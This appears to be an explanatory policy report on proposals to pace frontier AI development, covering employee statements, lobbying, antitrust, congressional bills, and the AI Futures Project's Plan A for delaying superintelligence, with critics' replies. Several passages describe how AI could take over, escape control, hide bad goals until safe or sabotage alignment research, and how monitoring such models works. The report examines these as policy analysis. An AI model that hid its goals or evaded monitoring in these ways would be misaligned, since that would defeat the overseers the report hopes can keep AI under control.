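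How much harm a mistake would do depends on how far ahead American labs are. If they are six months ahead and go at half speed while Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead lasts a year. The United States could use that year to negotiate and return to full speed if the talks failed, though it would then have no lead. Amodei argues that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills on export controls. One is the Chip Security Act, whose 2025 version would have required exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. Inspectors could use the same feature to verify a treaty.

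The US and Chinese governments have negotiated about AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement required no concessions or inspections, and an agreement on pacing would need both.

### Lobbying and competition law

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored one of the country's strongest AI safety laws, doubts that the companies sincerely support the statement their employees signed. He says technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

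The example is apt because no pacing agreement can work without audits. OpenAI replies that it is preparing safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy on reporting serious incidents. A company can reasonably oppose a badly written audit bill, but it should be able to name an audit bill it would support.

On September 3, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to set up a pacing framework immediately, which the labs would negotiate together and let outsiders verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators want this in addition to legislation, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

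Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, warned that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust issues. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the largest AI companies to delay better products looks like one. Good intentions may not protect the companies, since the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

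Companies have more freedom to agree on safety standards than on output or release dates. They could also make their commitments to an independent auditor instead of to one another. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for labs to stop related work together when tests find a dangerous capability, includes a version with a single auditor for all the labs. Using one auditor reduces the need to share secrets, but a court could still treat the arrangement as an agreement among competitors. A law requiring the limits would carry much less legal risk for the companies, which may be one reason the signatories addressed the government.

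Limits could also protect today's leaders, because audits cost small labs a larger share of their budgets. A $5 million audit is 0.05 percent of a $10 billion compute budget but 5 percent of a $100 million one. Regulators can avoid this by exempting small developers or paying for their audits. But if the limit itself holds back only the strongest models, smaller competitors can catch up, and the leaders lose most of their advantage. That makes it an odd choice for a company that only wants to protect its market, unless the rule also stops newcomers from reaching the limit.

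### The bills before Congress

In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By early December Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

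| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

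Only the SAFE AI Act would provide for pacing in the sense used in the employees' statement. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and by then sixfold yearly efficiency gains would have cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of about 15. The draft would at least put evaluators where they could see unreleased models. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, does less about a model that a company uses internally to build the next one.

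The bills also overlap with what Amodei wants. He has asked for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He opposes broad limits on state laws and wants companies to remain liable when they are careless. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for both chambers to set up a joint committee on automated AI research. Such a committee might help Congress deal with a subject that cuts across many existing committees, but its proposals would still need a majority.

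### Could employees force the issue?

The signatories are hard to replace, and their employers pay them accordingly. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired Altman, and he returned within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The Pentagon then used other contractors, including Palantir.

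Both cases show that staff can change what an employer does. OpenAI's employees had the support of nearly all their colleagues, a job offer from Microsoft, and a financial interest in Altman's return. A demand to slow down would have none of these advantages. Only 3.3 percent of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2026 statement by the first evening, and a long delay could sharply reduce the value of their shares. The Maven protest is the closer parallel, and the work continued elsewhere after it. The same could happen if researchers left one lab for another over safety.

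The statement put little pressure on employers. Several of the most prominent signatories run the companies, and the signatories addressed their request to the US government. To use their bargaining power, employees could ask for something specific, such as evaluators with full access by a certain date, and promise to stop working on the next training run if they didn't get it. If enough people at several labs made the same promise, no company could replace them by hiring from the others. One person's refusal achieves less. Jacob Coxon signed the statement in July and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and the company kept training models.

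Employees can also influence labs before they join. Amodei's story about recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic suggests that labs copy practices that attract good candidates. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead other labs to overestimate how much it matters to candidates. The effect on those labs could still be useful, and it would be stronger if candidates asked about evaluators and limits before accepting an offer, when a company is most eager to please them.

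The employees' bargaining power may not last. People still make most of the decisions about what to try next, so a lab would lose that judgment if its research team walked out today. If AI agents learn to make those decisions as well, managers will be able to carry on with far fewer researchers, and the employees most worried about automated research will have lost their best means of slowing it.

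## The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow AI development but didn't say how to use them. Nineteen days earlier, on July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, had published a detailed proposal called Plan A. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, how the United States and China could hold back superintelligence for a decade. Its six authors recommend the plan but don't expect it to happen, though they do intend their account of its consequences as a prediction.

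### The authors and their earlier forecast

Thomas Larsen, who had founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, led the work on the plan. His co-authors are Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Four of the six had also worked on the organization's first scenario, *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence within the year. Its authors considered that the single most likely date, but their median estimates were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and between 2031 and 2035 for the others.

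Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarizes how the authors have since graded their own forecasts. AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace they had forecast, and in August 2026 they put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. In mid-2025, models scored 74.5 percent on a test of fixing software bugs, while the authors had expected 85. The length of the coding tasks AI could complete grew almost exactly as predicted. The leading labs were closer together than expected, at most about two months apart instead of three to nine.

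*AI 2027* predicted superintelligence about 33 months after publication. If progress continues at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, superintelligence would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2029. This is a good record for such an aggressive forecast, but the predictions tested so far are mostly that existing trends would continue. The more disputed prediction, that superintelligence would follow within months once AI had automated AI research, remains untested.

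### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. In 2029, the US president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. Companies declare their large purchases of AI chips, starting with those that have bought about $100 million worth, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centers. Nobody may start a new training run in the meantime, but companies keep serving customers with their existing models. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute, and most other countries have joined a group called the Consortium.

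Training restarts in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. Companies must publish nearly all their research, including how they train their models, but not the models' weights or customers' conversations. Dozens of companies in many countries therefore catch up with the leaders. The Consortium steers them toward improving models through larger training runs rather than cleverer methods, because a government can switch off a data center but can't withdraw a method once it has been published.

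The ceiling stops rising in 2035, when models match the best human experts in every field. During the pause, Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers keep the models in secure data centers, where independently trained AIs monitor one another and teams of testers keep attacking the defenses. Researchers then use better training data and studies of the models' internal workings to make expert-level AIs that are honest. They put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, in the hope of designing systems that people can fully understand or even prove safe.

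Regulators begin to loosen the ceiling in 2040. By then the best models follow publicly known values, many companies and countries share control over them, and researchers have strong evidence that the next models will be safe too. The date is flexible. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says people should give trustworthy AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure.

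### Why about ten years?

Kokotajlo thinks a pause of a few months would be far too short. A capable model with bad goals might hide them until it no longer had to, so developers can't count on finding and fixing each problem as they go. He also expects labs to change how they build AI several times before superintelligence. If researchers have to stop and start again after some of these changes, the delays add up to years.

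The AI Futures Project has more sympathy for an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, and admits that this might be better than Plan A. Plan S would also be simpler for regulators to carry out. But the group expects it to collapse within a decade or so, and alignment researchers would have learned less in the meantime because they had only weaker models to study. Alexander points to arms control agreements as evidence that a halt might not last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips also keep getting cheaper, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

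Lifland compared the plans by estimating what would happen if the US government attempted each one starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | From automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
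| B: sabotage China's AI program and use the lead for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading lab gives up part of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A beats Plans B, C and D. These judgments come from people who already favored Plan A, and they disagree about how much it would help. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race at 10 percent, while Greenblatt puts it at 55 percent. All the authors put the chance under Plan A between 70 and 81 percent. By their estimates, the plan therefore adds at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt.

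When asked why he would promote such an unlikely plan, Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) invites others to write equally detailed scenarios for competing plans, because a plan's hidden difficulties often appear only when someone tries to describe it succeeding.

### What if one assumption is wrong?

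The scenario assumes that AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is the end of 2028, which would be too early for a deal made in 2029. If superintelligence were due in 2045, the deal might fall apart before anyone needed it. In the about 100 war games his group has run, the players representing the United States and China have quite often agreed to unplug their data centers, but usually only after an AI had escaped control.

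China or the United States might also refuse a deal. Kokotajlo leans toward thinking the United States is less likely to want one, because it is ahead. Without a deal, the best option in the table that doesn't involve sabotage is American regulation. The AI Futures Project has moved in this direction since July. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. They argue that this would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy. In November, Dean and Larsen estimated that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the automated takeoff by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

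The assumption about safety research is the most fragile. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, so the plan depends on AIs that do the research well and don't sabotage it. If the AIs fail, the rules allow the pause to continue for as long as necessary. But the AI Futures Project rejects a permanent halt because it expects such agreements to collapse, and a pause that lasted into the 2050s would face the same risk, with far more chips in the world.

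### When a delay ends suddenly

Those chips are the basis of the strongest objection to the plan. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from a research group that broadly supports the proposal, compares them to dry wood piling up beside a fire. The scenario holds back AI's ability to improve itself but lets the world's stock of compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, about five times as fast. So

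speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

If the deal broke down in 2033, a process that would have taken a year in 2029 would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same process would take 14 hours. Companies would also have published methods that the Consortium had forbidden, and a cheater could apply them all at once.

The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could seize or destroy the other's data centers without attacking the other's home territory. The new chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal failed, both sides would lose the chips they had added since 2029 and return to roughly where they started.

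Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centers. Under nuclear deterrence, a government holds back from attacking because it fears retaliation. Here the same fear would hold China back from punishing an American violation, since China would lose its own data centers in return. Both countries would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centers, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. If the other country hesitated for even a few days, the cheater might have enough time to copy its new models to a safe place.

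Kokotajlo replies that the step has to hurt the country that takes it, or governments would threaten it even in tariff disputes. He expects them to take it only if they are about to lose all power to a rival. That explains why the step should be painful, but it doesn't show that a president would take it in time. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centers without human approval, which would give AI that power years before anyone had solved alignment.

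How much this matters depends on how dangerous the alternatives are. Suppose that the world has a 90 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover if the deal holds and only 5 percent if it breaks. The plan then beats an alternative when

0.05 + 0.85 × (chance that the deal holds) > chance of avoiding a takeover under the alternative

Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 25 percent in a race, and the plan improves on that if the deal has more than a 24 percent chance of holding. He puts the chance at 45 percent under American regulation, which raises the threshold for the deal to 47 percent. Someone who thinks the world has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a takeover without the plan should reject it unless the deal is certain to hold.

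Forethought leans toward stopping the growth of compute and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips that companies had already built. The main drawback is that better methods may lead to models that no longer reason in readable text, which would make them harder to monitor. Better methods also leak more easily to secret projects.

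### Secret projects

The AI Futures Project put a good deal of effort into considering how countries might cheat. In one side story, the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Alexander estimates that a country might hide 1.5 percent of chips, slightly more than in the scenario, and says that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

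That estimate depends on how much compute affects the speed of AI progress. Suppose a race using all the compute available in 2029 would take one year to reach superintelligence. The table compares an open race after a breakdown in 2033, which would have a hundred times that compute, with a secret project, which would have a hundredth of it.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Open race in 2033 | Secret project |
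|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 years |
| 5 times (the authors' estimate) | 2 weeks | 25 years |
| 10 times | 4 days | 100 years |

Secret projects would be faster than this because they could copy published research. But the stronger the objection about secret projects is, the weaker the objection about the deal breaking down. If compute matters a great deal, hidden chips are a small threat, but a breakdown would be very dangerous. If it matters little, a breakdown would be less sudden, but a secret project could win while the deal is still in force.

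Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who believes a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big labs to do it in a few months, and so should be even more afraid of the present race. This is a good argument against racing, but the plan would still fail if a hidden cluster could do this. A breakthrough that needed very little compute would be just as damaging to the plan. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one reader replies that such breakthroughs seem to have been rare and that nothing in the plan makes them more likely.

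### Who would control AI?

Under the plan, many companies would have equally good models, so no single chief executive could use a lead in AI to seize power, but governments would gain power. The policy analyst Séb Krier objects that the plan expands state power in the name of transparency. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement thinks that politicians who believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies, since they could hardly make such a deal with China while leaving the technology in private hands.

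The AI Futures Project replies that it doesn't propose nationalization, and that the US government already has strong powers over AI companies, which more openness would let the public see. Kokotajlo would add a check on the president, such as oversight by a congressional committee or a body like the Supreme Court. Mowshowitz answers that big problems often come with real downsides, that people shouldn't equate such measures with authoritarianism, and that the plan includes serious efforts to limit the harm.

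These replies address abuse inside the United States better than they address the power of the two governments that set the ceiling. Alexander describes the other members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Forethought also worries about the balance between the United States and China. Under the plan, China's share of the world's compute rises from 8 percent before the deal to 20 percent in 2040, while the American share falls from 80 to 35 percent. Chinese companies can also read all the published research. If a race then resumed and nobody destroyed the new data centers, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today.

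Citizens would also depend more on their governments. In accounts of the scenario, between 8 and 17 percent of Americans have paid work in the late 2030s. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays from fees on compute and robots. It starts at $45,000 a year for each American adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, when people in other countries receive an average of $9,000. Kokotajlo himself warns that governments have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer need, and the dividend would not replace the bargaining power people lose when they stop earning wages.

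### The cost to investors and economies

Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We’re not exactly de-growthers." In the plan's economic model, real output grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. AIs and robots do 85 percent of all work, measured by value, in 2035, up from 20 percent. Governments then use tradable compute permits to keep economies from more than doubling each year. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035, which would partly answer the objection that people would die during the delay.

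James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that the economy could grow 50 percent in a year. He says even five years would be a remarkably short time for a rich economy to grow that much. Mowshowitz also finds the plan too optimistic but thinks it would still work with much weaker growth. He is right about the safety measures, which don't depend on a boom, but the dividend does. At $45,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults, it would cost about $12 trillion a year, around two-fifths of what the American economy produces today. With slower growth the government couldn't pay it, though fewer people would have lost their jobs.

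The plan's headline figures are for growth under the plan and don't measure what the world would give up by not racing. Kokotajlo gave no number when asked how much economies would lose if the two countries destroyed each other's data centers. He said only that the loss would start out significant and grow.

A rough calculation suggests why investors would resist. Suppose they value a lab at $1 trillion for profits they expect in the 2030s, and the plan delays those profits by five years. If they want a return of 10 percent a year, the lab is now worth about $620 billion. If competition from rivals using its published methods then halves those profits, it is worth $310 billion. The duty to publish could therefore hurt shareholders about as much as the delay, and the labs would still owe the money they have promised for computing capacity. Forethought points out that Nvidia has lobbied successfully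 against export controls on its chips, which threatened far less of its business than this plan would.

As a first step, Kokotajlo suggests requiring labs to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent. He expects the economy to benefit, because more chips would be available for customers and AI would become cheaper.
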